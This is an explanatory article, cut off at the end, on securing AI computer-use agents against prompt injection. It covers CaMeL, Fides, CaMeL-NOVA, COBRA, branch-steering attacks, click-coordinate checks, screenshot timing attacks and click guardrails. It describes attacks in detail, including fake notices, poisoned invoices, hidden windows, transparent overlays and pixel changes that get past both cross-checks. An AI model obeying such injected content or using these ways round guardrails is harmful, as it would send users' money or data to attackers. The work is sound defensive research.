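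*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, gives an example in which a reply goes to the correct recipient but leaks private data. Under the plan, the quarantined model receives a user's private notes and a stranger's email and writes a reply, which is then sent to the stranger. An instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes in the reply.

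### Tracking where each value came from

DeepMind's CaMeL, which also influenced Chrome's critic, addresses this gap by tracking where data comes from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter that runs the program records which values each value came from. A policy can then allow an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. An address that the quarantined model found in a stranger's message is not trusted, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user.

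The same method could catch a false bank account on the supplier's invoice. The interpreter's records show that the account number came from the photograph, and a policy could require it to match the supplier's account on file. Someone has to write that policy, and it would also stop a payment when the supplier had changed banks. Willison worries that users have to maintain these policies and may tire of being asked to approve actions.

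At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed a related system called Fides. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. Data derived from several sources takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. For example, if an assistant combines a ledger entry with a delivery note, the permitted readers of the result are

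{clerk, manager, auditor} ∩ {manager, auditor, supplier} = {manager, auditor}

A policy check before each tool call would therefore block an email of the result to the supplier, who may read only one of the two sources. Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Fides stopped every attack when the policies were on. Practical attacks were possible without them, so hiding data from the planner was not enough by itself.

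CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, whereas Fides calls its planner again after each step and hides untrusted results behind names. The Fides planner may look at a hidden result, but the system treats its later decisions as untrusted and restricts what it can do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce the number of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair because it assumes the undefended agent may act without asking anyone, which few firms would allow for consequential actions.

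Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Fides is available to developers as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. In Microsoft's example, an assistant reads a bug report that contains a malicious instruction and opens a private file. It then cannot post a public comment without a person's approval, because the private file is part of its context. However, Fides relies on developers to supply the labels, and it treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public.

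### Why a click is harder to check than an email

A request to send an email names its recipient, so a policy has something to examine. A computer-use agent's request may be only `click(412, 640)`. As with the buttons in Chrome, nothing in that request shows what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues therefore left CaMeL's data policies out of CaMeL-NOVA and treated the result as a worst case for the two-model design. (Checking what is under the pointer just before a click is a separate control.)

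The other difficulty is planning without seeing the screen. In AgentDojo, the planner has information about which tools exist and what kind of result each one returns. On a real computer, it has no information about whether a browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page or where a button is. An ordinary computer-use agent gets this information from screenshots, but letting the planner read them would expose it to injection again.

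In NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"), the planner prepares for the likely possibilities in advance. At each step, the perception model describes the screen. The plan compares this description with an expected state and acts only if they match. Otherwise, it continues with a fallback the planner has already written.

### A plan for downloading an invoice

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to download the newest invoice from a supplier's portal, which is already open. A much shortened plan might look like this:

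```
page = describe_screen("What is open? Is anything covering it?")

if verify(page, "A notice covers the page") == OK:
    button = find("the button that closes the notice")
    if button was found:
        click(button)
        page = describe_screen("What is open now?")

if verify(page, "The list of invoices is open") == OK:
    link = find("the download link for the newest invoice")
    if link was found:
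        click(link)
    else:
        stop("No download link")
else:
    stop("The list of invoices is not open")
```

The planner writes all of this from the clerk's request and a description of the available functions. The interpreter then runs it line by line. For `describe_screen` and `find`, it gives a screenshot to the perception model, which returns a description or a pair of coordinates. For `verify`, a quarantined model compares the description with the expected state and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses that result to choose the branch.

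Now suppose the portal displays an image containing an instruction to email the firm's customer records to a stranger. The perception model may treat the instruction as genuine and repeat it in its description, which the interpreter stores in `page`. The plan uses `page` only as an input to `verify`, and the interpreter never runs the contents of a variable as code. The planner has already finished and receives nothing from the screen. Since the plan contains no line that sends an email, no wording in the image can make the agent send one.

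The image can still affect the answers to `verify` and the coordinates from `find`. Those answers determine whether the agent clicks, and where.

### Plans with forty branches

Real plans are far longer than this example. Foerster and colleagues compared the average plan for three set-ups:

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, without NOVA | Computer use, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
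| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. The researchers put routines that nearly every task needs, such as closing cookie notices and retrying failed clicks, into the planner's standing instructions.

On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, an agent using the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B for perception completed 35 with NOVA's additional branches and 11 without NOVA. Plans made without NOVA often had no fallback, so one unexpected screen could make all the later steps fail.

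### How much ability the agent keeps

The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 jobs in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The researchers first ran three agents without the defence, then measured how many of the tasks each had solved CaMeL-NOVA could also solve:

| Perception model | Tasks it had solved undefended | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
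| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 | 57 | 62 |

The study's headline result is that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from the last row, where it solved 62 of 109 tasks in at least one of five attempts. With one attempt, it solved 31 of 109, or 28%. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one. OSWorld has scripts for this, but a clerk would have to check the work herself, and a failed attempt might leave a partial entry in the ledger.

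The 57% is a share of a reduced score, because the undefended Claude agent was limited to 15 steps and scored 37.7% on OSWorld, well below its published 58.1% with 50 steps. However, the comparison also puts CaMeL-NOVA at a disadvantage, because it uses only the 109 tasks that Claude happened to solve once. A second undefended run would probably miss some of them too, and CaMeL-NOVA gets no credit for solving tasks that Claude had failed.

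The study also reports a gain of up to 19% for small models. Over the whole benchmark, CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS scored 29.0%, compared with 24.4% for UI-TARS alone. But CaMeL-NOVA had three attempts at each task and UI-TARS had one. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default because no script can check them. With those tasks included, CaMeL-NOVA scored 81 of 369 on a single attempt, or about 22%, slightly below UI-TARS alone.

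A strong planner helped to keep that loss small. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, replacing it with OpenCUA or Claude as the perception model raised the five-attempt score by only one or two tasks. Changing the planner mattered much more. The researchers tried nine planners on 17 tasks, with UI-TARS for perception:

| Planner | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 70.6% |
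| Grok-4 | 29.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.2% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-5 leads only when it can retry. Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks on the first attempt, but its later plans closely resembled the first and usually failed in the same way. With only 17 tasks, each accounts for almost six percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. All nine models date from 2025, and Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to improve the results without changes to the security design.

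### What the isolation costs

On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) as the undefended agent. The planner and other paid models cost $5.40 in total for up to five attempts at each task. That figure excludes the cost of running UI-TARS on the researchers' own machines.

The researchers also built Fides-NOVA, a version based on Fides. It calls the planner again at every step and sends it the whole history. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07. Within five attempts, it solved 40 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks, only one more than CaMeL-NOVA despite the higher cost.

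The Fides version also needed weaker isolation. Fides normally hides even yes-or-no answers from its planner, which would have left the planner unable to react to the screen. The researchers passed these answers to the planner but limited the number of queries, since repeated queries could gradually reveal what was on the screen.

### Branch steering

The plan for downloading an invoice includes a branch that closes a notice. Suppose an advertisement on the portal looks like a notice with a "close" button. The perception model reports that a notice covers the page, and `find` returns the position of the advertisement's button. The interpreter then runs `click(button)`, as the plan specifies, and the browser opens the attacker's site. If that site imitates the supplier's list of invoices, the next check may also pass, and the agent then downloads a file the attacker chose.

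Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which a false reading of the screen leads the agent down a harmful route already in the plan. The attacker doesn't need to give the agent an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions on web pages would not necessarily help.

The fallbacks that make NOVA useful also give an attacker more to work with. An average plan had 24 branches that depended on a model's reading of the screen. If these were all yes-or-no choices, one after another, an attacker who controlled every answer could choose among

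2²⁴ = 16,777,216

routes. Real plans nest many of their branches, which reduces the number. Every route consists of actions the planner wrote, but a click that is harmless in one place can be harmful in another.

### Two cross-checks that failed

The researchers tested two defences that compare independent readings of the same screen. The first compared the perception model's answer with the page's structure, which is the browser's record of the page's text, links and frames. For example, an advertisement might look like a cookie notice in the screenshot but be labelled as an advertisement in the structure. This defence worked against some simple banners. But some advertising formats let the advertiser supply code as well as a picture, and that code changes what the structure shows.

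The second defence added another model, from a different company, to judge whether the screenshot supported the first model's answer. It had trouble distinguishing fake notices from real ones. The page-structure check caught 6 of 10 simpler attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The combined defence caught 5 of 10 more advanced attacks and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 tasks. The false alarms occurred mostly because the defences mistook genuine cookie notices for fakes. With the second defence, token use rose from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

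Another attack altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the perception model selected the wrong link elsewhere on the page and generated a plausible reason. It got past both defences, even when they were set to tolerate many false alarms. The researchers had access to the internals of UI-TARS and knew the agent's task, so the attack would be harder against a private model with an unknown task. It still shows that agreement between two checks is weak evidence if an attacker can influence the input to both.

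One failed attack suggests that narrowing a plan's searches is an easy way to improve security. Some plans searched specifically for a button, and a plain picture advertisement contains no real button for the page-structure search to find. This left the attacker fewer ways to supply a false answer.

### What the guarantee still rules out

Foerster and colleagues argue that control-flow integrity is valuable even though branch steering remains possible, because an attacker is limited to what the plan already contains:

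| Attacker's aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Run an action absent from the plan | Impossible by design |
| Open the attacker's site | One false reading of a common screen element |
| Make the task fail | One false reading |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already does so, and at least two false readings that fit together |
| Steal data | A plan that already reads data and then sends it, with both steps compromised |

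In the download task, the plan never opens the customer database, so an image on the portal cannot cause the agent to send customer records. A single successful injection could make an ordinary agent with the same access send them.

The argument is weaker when the user's own task is sensitive. The estimate of two false readings for a money transfer assumes that the attacker must misdirect both the recipient field and the confirmation button. If the clerk asks the agent to pay whatever account the invoice names, the attacker only needs to put a false account number on the invoice. The perception model would read that number correctly, and the agent would send the money to the attacker by clicking the genuine confirmation button.

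A person or a program can inspect a complete plan before anything runs, although few clerks would read 213 lines of code. Other controls, such as ceLLMate's checks on web requests, can work alongside the plan. The design also helps with privacy, because a company's cloud model can plan without receiving any screenshots while a small local model reads the screen.

### COBRA: limits for each branch

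To measure how serious branch steering is, some of the same researchers later built a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medical doses (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*). CaMeL-NOVA ended in the harmful outcome in 65 of 74 attack set-ups, compared with 67 for an ordinary agent that plans as it goes. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection in these tests. The researchers designed the tasks to contain a harmful route, so the figures do not estimate the risk in everyday use.

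One group of these attacks was meant to introduce actions from outside the plan. CaMeL-NOVA should make that impossible, yet 89% of them succeeded. The benchmark counts any harmful outcome as a success, however it came about, so the attacks may have worked through actions already in the plan.

The researchers' new system, COBRA, keeps the fixed plan and adds limits to each branch. Before the agent sees the screen, a trusted model specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. A modified version of ceLLMate then checks the web requests that result from clicks, and a second program checks MCP calls. If the active branch permits a price of $40, COBRA blocks a request for $80, regardless of the perception model's output. When the user's request lacks an important value, such as a delivery address, the planner is supposed to ask for it instead of taking it from the page. It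 did so in 20 of 22 cases.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's success on harmless tasks. The effect of planning before seeing the screen is clearer in a test where COBRA and an ordinary agent both used Claude Sonnet 5 and had five attempts at each task. COBRA completed 140 of 361 tasks, about three-quarters of the ordinary agent's 184. On 86 tasks that CaMeL-NOVA had also tried, COBRA completed 36 and CaMeL-NOVA completed 22, but COBRA had five attempts at each task and CaMeL-NOVA had three.

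How well the limits work depends on the model that writes them. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and found that the model had set the right limits in 28. Of the other two, one blocked a legitimate action and one allowed a forbidden action. COBRA also relies on sitemaps like ceLLMate's. In a separate benchmark, 14 attacks that stayed on a permitted site all succeeded without sitemaps, and none succeeded with them.

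Like ceLLMate, COBRA has to read an order's total from the page if the request omits it, and an advertisement there might show a false total. COBRA also does not check emails sent through a desktop program or changes to local files.

### Letting the planner see part of the screen

In other follow-up work, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the planner has to be completely blind. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, they replace untrusted parts of a web page, such as reviews and advertisements, with labelled blanks. The agent sees the rest and chooses its actions one at a time. If it needs information from a blank, a quarantined model reads the hidden content and may return only a restricted type of answer, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no.

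None of Nikolić and colleagues' attacks succeeded, and the cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of an undefended agent. The guarantee requires a correct label for every part of the page. Website owners could supply the labels, but the researchers also had a model infer them from the page's structure. In the invoice task, a blank would replace the whole photograph, so the agent would still depend on the quarantined model for the total.

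Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, report that inferred labels can be unreliable. When they tested the masking method with one open model, 44.1% of the untrusted free text remained visible. Their system, SA-CUA, hides all page and application content at first and reveals only what fixed rules identify as trusted. A missing rule therefore makes the agent less capable but does not expose it to an attacker. SA-CUA also refuses clicks in untrusted regions, which would block the click on the fake notice. On one benchmark it completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL-NOVA, and no attacks succeeded against it.

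Seip and colleagues point out that restricting answers to yes or no doesn't prevent branch steering, since a single false "yes" can select the harmful branch. SA-CUA therefore checks an untrusted value before the planner may use it. Suppose a user wants a software package that a forum post recommends. First, a component that has not seen the post uses trusted sources to list the packages that would fit the description. A fixed rule then compares the name in the post with that list. The post's author can make the comparison fail, but cannot get a package accepted unless it is already on the list.

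## Click coordinates: checking what is under the pointer

A rule based on tool names can let an agent fetch web pages but forbid it to send email, because those are separate tools. On a desktop, an agent may use the same click tool to open a report, send a message or delete a customer record. A request such as `click(450, 320)` doesn't show which of these the click will do. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't ensure that the agent clicks the right thing either, because a deceived perception model can return the wrong coordinates for a click the plan allows.

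The application therefore has to find out what is at that position before it clicks. It can run these checks in order:

1. Validate the request. Both coordinates must be finite numbers that fall inside the screenshot.
2. Convert them from screenshot pixels to display pixels.
3. Identify the element at that position, using the page's structure or the program's accessibility data.
4. Apply a policy to the element: allow the click, refuse it or ask the user.
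5. Confirm that the screen has not changed since the screenshot, then click immediately.

The last check comes at the end because the earlier ones take time, especially if a person has to answer.

### Bounds and scaling

In a screenshot 1,440 pixels wide, x runs from 0 to 1,439. The application should reject a value outside that range instead of moving it to the nearest edge. Moving it would turn an obvious mistake into a real click on whatever is at the edge, often a taskbar or a close button. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026), a system that uses several models to locate screen elements, also treats such coordinates as invalid.

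Anthropic's published sample of a bounds check covers only left clicks that come with coordinates, so a developer who copied it as is would let double clicks and drags through unchecked. Coordinates are optional in Anthropic's tool, and a click without them lands wherever the pointer already is. For such a click, the application has to read the pointer's position and check that.

Conversion is necessary because developers often shrink screenshots before sending them to a model. OpenAI reports good results at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900. Suppose the real display is 2560 by 1600 and the application reduces it to 1440 by 900. The factor is

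2560 / 1440 = 1600 / 900 ≈ 1.78

so a click that the model places at (612, 410) belongs at

(612 × 2560/1440, 410 × 1600/900) ≈ (1088, 729)

Without the conversion, the click would land 476 pixels too far left and 319 too high. The bounds check would not catch this, because (612, 410) is a valid position on both the screenshot and the display.

The coordinate conversion can go wrong in several ways. If the application shrank the same display to 1600 by 900, the scale factor would be 1.6 horizontally and 1.78 vertically, and the distortion could itself make the model miss small targets. Macs with Retina displays measure mouse positions in units two pixels wide, so the click in the example goes to (544, 364). When Claude zooms in on part of the screen, it still gives coordinates for the full screenshot, so the application must not adjust them for the zoom.

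### Identifying the element

Correctly scaled coordinates can still point to the wrong thing, and Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate coordinates. In a browser, the application can check a position with `elementFromPoint`, a standard function that returns the topmost element that would receive a click there. The application first has to adjust the coordinates for the browser's toolbars and page zoom. If the function returns a frame, the application has to repeat the lookup inside it. Desktop programs often provide similar information, such as "button, Post payment", through the accessibility interfaces that screen readers use.

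For the accounts assistant, a policy might look like this:

| Element at the position | Decision |
|---|---|
| "Save draft" in the ledger | Allow |
| "Post payment" in the ledger | Ask the clerk |
| "Delete customer" in the ledger | Refuse |
| Frame from an advertising network | Refuse |
| Anything not listed, or no element found | Refuse |

The policy is deterministic, but it depends on names somebody else wrote. The firm can rely on the names in its own ledger software. On an unfamiliar website, the page's author can name a payment button "Continue", and Foerster and colleagues found that some advertisements can also alter the page structure. For such sites, the policy should depend mainly on facts the author can't choose freely, such as the page's origin.

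An agent could get around the policy if the application checked only what is under the pointer. Pressing Enter activates the element that has keyboard focus, wherever the pointer is. An agent blocked from clicking "Delete customer" could press Tab until the button had focus, then press Enter. Anthropic's tool accepts up to 100 key presses in one request. The application should look up the focused element before it sends a keystroke and apply the same policy to it.

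Developers can also avoid coordinates. OpenAI suggests a browser tool that selects an element with a locator, a description such as a button's role and name. Anthropic offers a browser tool that acts on the page itself. A locator needs no scaling, and the application can check the element directly.

### When no element data exists

A remote desktop session arrives as video of another computer's screen, and some websites draw their entire interface on a canvas, which appears in the page structure as a single rectangle. In these cases the application can still check that the click is within bounds and confirm which window is in front. If the layout never changes, it can permit clicks only inside certain rectangles. It can also run text recognition or an image classifier on the pixels around the pointer, or show a person the spot, but none of these checks establishes what the click will do.

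A firm can limit the damage by giving the agent a restricted account. If the account can't delete customers, a click on "Delete customer" fails even if every check on the picture was wrong.

Asking the model to locate a target twice can reveal some accidental errors. Phoulady and Phoulady had a model locate each target on the full screen and then in an enlarged crop. The second answer was wrong 9.8% of the time when the two answers were within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, and 40.3% of the time when they were further apart. An application could pause when the answers are further apart, although it would miss errors where the two answers agree. This check does little against deception, because a fake button looks the same in both views.

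### Changes between the screenshot and the click

A model needs several seconds to turn a screenshot into a click, and the screen can change in the meantime. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Security engineers call this kind of gap a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An image loader has the same weakness if it looks up a host name once to check the address and again to fetch the image.

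On the web, an attacker needs only control of a page, and an ordinary page can cause the problem by accident. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where a late advertisement can cover the place an agent has decided to click. They define the failure by what an action refers to. If s₁ is the page when the agent observes it, s₂ is the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to on page s, then the action has gone astray when

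Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In the five cases where the layout changed, the seven agents that click by coordinates all failed, while the three that select elements through the page structure clicked the right element. If the chosen element had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of hitting something else.

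All ten agents failed when a value changed. In one test, the user wants to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500, the page updates it to $700, and the agent buys the ticket. The "buy" button is the same element throughout, so an element lookup would approve the click. A purchase policy therefore has to check the price again just before the click, as well as identify the button.

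The researchers' defence records relevant changes to the page while the model is working, and cancels the action if it finds any. An OpenAI sample agent that had failed in all 14 cases failed in none after they added the defence, with each case run ten times. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

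These figures count only wrong actions, so an agent that cancelled every click would also have scored perfectly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as an advertisement refreshing, can cause needless pauses. An application could cancel a click only when the chosen element changes, but it might then miss a new price elsewhere on the page.

Xu studied a stronger attacker, who already has a program running on the same desktop. In one attack, the program keeps a window hidden until a second after the screenshot, then places it over the "Place Order" button. The window received all 45 of Claude's clicks. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and checks for changes in a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target, then in the rest of the screen, and finally in the list of open windows. It stopped all 180 trials of this attack and a related one, taking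 under 0.1 seconds each time.

There were no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The second comparison cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is an area about 64 pixels square, so one animated advertisement could repeatedly cancel the agent's clicks.

When the attacker put a transparent layer over the page, the defence cancelled only one of 45 clicks, and that was because of unrelated movement in the browser. The layer redirected the order without changing any pixels. An element lookup just before the click would have found the layer, since it was the topmost element. A lookup would not help if the attacker changed only where the genuine button sends the order. The application would then need to check the resulting web request, as ceLLMate does.

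Comparing the screen with the original screenshot also stops working when a model requests several actions at once, because the first click may change the screen as intended, for example by opening a menu. The model chose all the coordinates before the menu opened, so the application must look up the element under the pointer again before each later action.

### The visual confused deputy

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat all these mismatches as one security problem. Like Hardy's compiler, a computer-use agent acts with its own authority, but it picks its target by appearance. It becomes a visual confused deputy when the element the model means to click differs from the element at those coordinates on the real display. Liu and colleagues give three causes:

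- **Grounding errors.** Grounding means matching a described element, such as "the Save button", to its position in a screenshot. The model may simply get the position wrong.
- **Altered screenshots.** Compromised agent software changes the picture before the model receives it.
- **Timing.** The screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

Their guardrail runs outside the agent and checks each proposed click in two ways. The image channel crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click position and compares it with reference pictures of dangerous-looking buttons, such as a red "Delete All", and safe-looking ones, such as a green "Save". The text channel compares the agent's stated reason for the click with short descriptions of dangerous and safe actions. In the basic version, the guardrail blocks the click if the closest match in either channel is dangerous.

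The check takes about 14 milliseconds on an AMD MI300X, a powerful data-centre chip, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes. It can also work on a remote desktop or a canvas, where an element lookup can't. However, the check is probabilistic, and each firm has to build and maintain its own reference sets, which Xu considers a serious burden for general-purpose agents.

### How well the guardrail works

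The main test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional programs with small, crowded controls. No agent took part; the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones for each screenshot. In the best version of the guardrail, the text channel can block clicks that the image channel allows, but cannot allow clicks that the image channel blocks. This version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall) and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones (its specificity). It therefore missed about 98 of 780 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 of 260 correct ones.

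A specificity of 88.8% is low for something that runs at every click. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 20 correct clicks is

1 − 0.888²⁰ ≈ 0.91

or 91%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the guardrail will probably make the same mistake each time it meets the same button. The image channel alone was right in 98% of cases in Photoshop but only 75% in PowerPoint, so interruptions would be rare in some programs and constant in others. The average of 2.2 false blocks per 20 correct clicks does not depend on independence.

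The image channel also fails on neutral buttons. Liu and colleagues tested 20 cases, half of them dangerous, with plain grey buttons such as "Send", "Confirm" and "Run". The image channel blocked none of the dangerous cases, because a "Send" button looks the same whatever it sends. The text channel classified all 20 correctly.

That perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because in the dangerous cases the stated reason openly described the harm, as in "sending stolen API keys to external server". A model deceived by the poisoned invoice would more likely repeat the reason in the invoice, such as sending records to a supplier's verification service. When Liu and colleagues used the text channel alone on the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, it blocked every click, correct or not. The stated reason may also be unavailable, since Anthropic's current computer-use models omit their thinking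 text by default and developers have to request a summary.

A smaller test used 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. According to the researchers, only one of the seven was a real mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent meant to cancel a software update but was about to install it. In the other six cases, the button only resembled a dangerous one. The two false blocks stopped a legitimate email and a deletion the user had requested.

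### What the demonstration assumes

To show that the problem is exploitable, Liu and colleagues built a dashboard for security analysts. One button acknowledges an alert and another resets credentials, which only an administrator should do. Altered agent software swaps the images of the two buttons in the screenshot, so a model trying to acknowledge the alert would give the position of the reset button. In the test, a script rather than a model clicked that position, and the reset dialog opened.

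The missing model is a minor weakness, since a model that receives only the altered screenshot has no evidence that it was altered. The assumption about the attacker matters more, because software that can alter the screenshot also performs the clicks and could press the reset button without deceiving anyone. The deception helps the attacker hide the click, because the log afterwards contains an innocent request and a matching screenshot.

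An attacker who controls only an image, such as an invoice, can draw a button in it, but a click on the drawing lands on the image. A hostile web page can do more with clickjacking, which places a transparent frame from another site over a decoy button. Many sites prevent this by refusing to load in other sites' frames. Looking up the element under the pointer would also find the frame and reveal its origin.

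If the agent software is compromised, the guardrail needs an authentic screenshot, taken directly from the display. If it received the altered copy, it would find "Acknowledge Alert" at the click position and allow the click. The guardrail must also control the only route to the mouse, or the compromised software could bypass it. The stated reason passes through the same software, which could replace it with something harmless, so only the image channel would offer much protection. Liu and colleagues claim that the guardrail covers grounding errors and some altered screenshots. They do not claim that it covers timing, and the comparisons by Xu and by Jiang and colleagues are better suited to that.

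### How often models now miss

Liu and colleagues also argue that wrong clicks are so common that an attack would be hard to distinguish from them. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that 56.7% of computer-use agents' actions miss their target. That benchmark measures whether agents complete whole tasks. The best single model it tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3%, so 56.7% appears to be the share of tasks it failed. The tasks took about 20 steps on average, so a 4% failure rate per step would be enough to produce that result if every step had to succeed and failures were independent.

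Their direct measurements of grounding come from 2025 publications, and newer systems do far better on the same benchmark:

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o with OS-Atlas-7B | 48.1% |
| GroundCascade (2026) | 85.3% |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 (2026) | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 92.7% |

Liu and colleagues used the scores in the first four rows to predict that grounding errors would persist "for the foreseeable future". Phoulady and Phoulady report the other three. The best score has risen from 48.1% to 92.7%, so the error rate has fallen from about one click in two to about one in 14.

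Accuracy still depends heavily on the test. *GUI-Lens* (2026) reports 96.8% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2, with icons slightly harder to find than text. GroundCascade reaches only about 72% on UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop programs. Accurate clicks also do not guarantee a finished task. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of whole tasks.

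Better grounding makes the guardrail less useful. Suppose Astra makes 1,000 clicks on screens as hard as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and the guardrail performs as it did in its own test:

| | Clicks | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 73 | 64 | 9 |
| Right target | 927 | 104 | 823 |

The guardrail would still remove most of the errors, but about 62% of the clicks it blocked would be correct. In the original test, only 4% were, because three-quarters of the simulated clicks were wrong. On easier screens, where Astra presumably misses less often, the share of correct clicks among those blocked would be even higher.

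Better grounding does not address altered screenshots or timing, and it may help the attacker. Xu's hidden window caught all of Claude's clicks but none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because Qwen3.6-plus clicked slightly below the window. Xu points out that an attacker who had studied where the model tends to click could move the window.

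## OpenAI and Anthropic computer-use tools: where an approval step must sit

A check on a click may lead to an approval step, in which a person must accept a specific action, such as posting a payment, before it runs. Developers using the computer-use tools from OpenAI and Anthropic have to build most of this step themselves. It can stop an action only if it comes between the model's request and the click.

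### Who performs the click

With both tools, the developer's application performs the clicks. In OpenAI's format, a request for clicks arrives with the status "completed". OpenAI explains that this means only that the model has finished generating the request, though it can look as if the clicks have already happened.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a short program that operates the browser, which the application then runs. One program can click many times, and it may read a value from the page and use it in the next step. A person who approves the program beforehand can't know what that value will be. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions the program calls, such as the one that clicks. The program must have no other way to control the mouse. OpenAI warns that restricting Python's global variables does not create a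 security boundary.

### A payment in one response

According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, each call in the preview version of the company's tool contained one action, while the released version allows a list of them. Claude can also return several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch action. Batches save time because the application doesn't have to call the model after every action.

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,840 through the bank's website. The payment page is already open, and the model returns six requests together:

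| | Request | Effect | Application's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click at (420, 310) | Selects the account field | Run |
| 2 | Type the account number | Fills in the field | Run |
| 3 | Click at (420, 380) | Selects the amount field | Run |
| 4 | Type "1840.00" | Fills in the field | Run |
| 5 | Click at (640, 520) | Presses "Pay now" | Stop and ask |
| 6 | Take a screenshot | Shows the result | Wait |

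If an application checks only the first action in a batch, such as a harmless click in an empty field, and then runs the rest, a payment later in the batch can go through before the model receives another screenshot. Anthropic advises developers to ask for any human confirmation "before each block runs", where a block is one action. OpenAI likewise tells them to stop before the first action that needs confirmation.

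The payment could also start before request 5 if the text in request 4 ended with a line break, because typing it might press Enter and submit the form. Request 2 can be sensitive too, because OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. The clerk has asked the agent to enter payment details at the firm's own bank, so the application can let request 2 run there. On an unfamiliar site, the application should stop and ask.

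If the clerk refuses the payment, the application has to tell the model which actions ran. Anthropic's API rejects the next message unless it contains a result for every request in the batch. The application would report four actions as done, one as refused and one as not executed. It should also clear the form, since a later press of Enter could still submit it.

Developers can set Anthropic's tool to return only one action per turn. This makes pausing simpler, but the payment then takes six exchanges with the model, and the application still has to check each action.

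### OpenAI's safety checks

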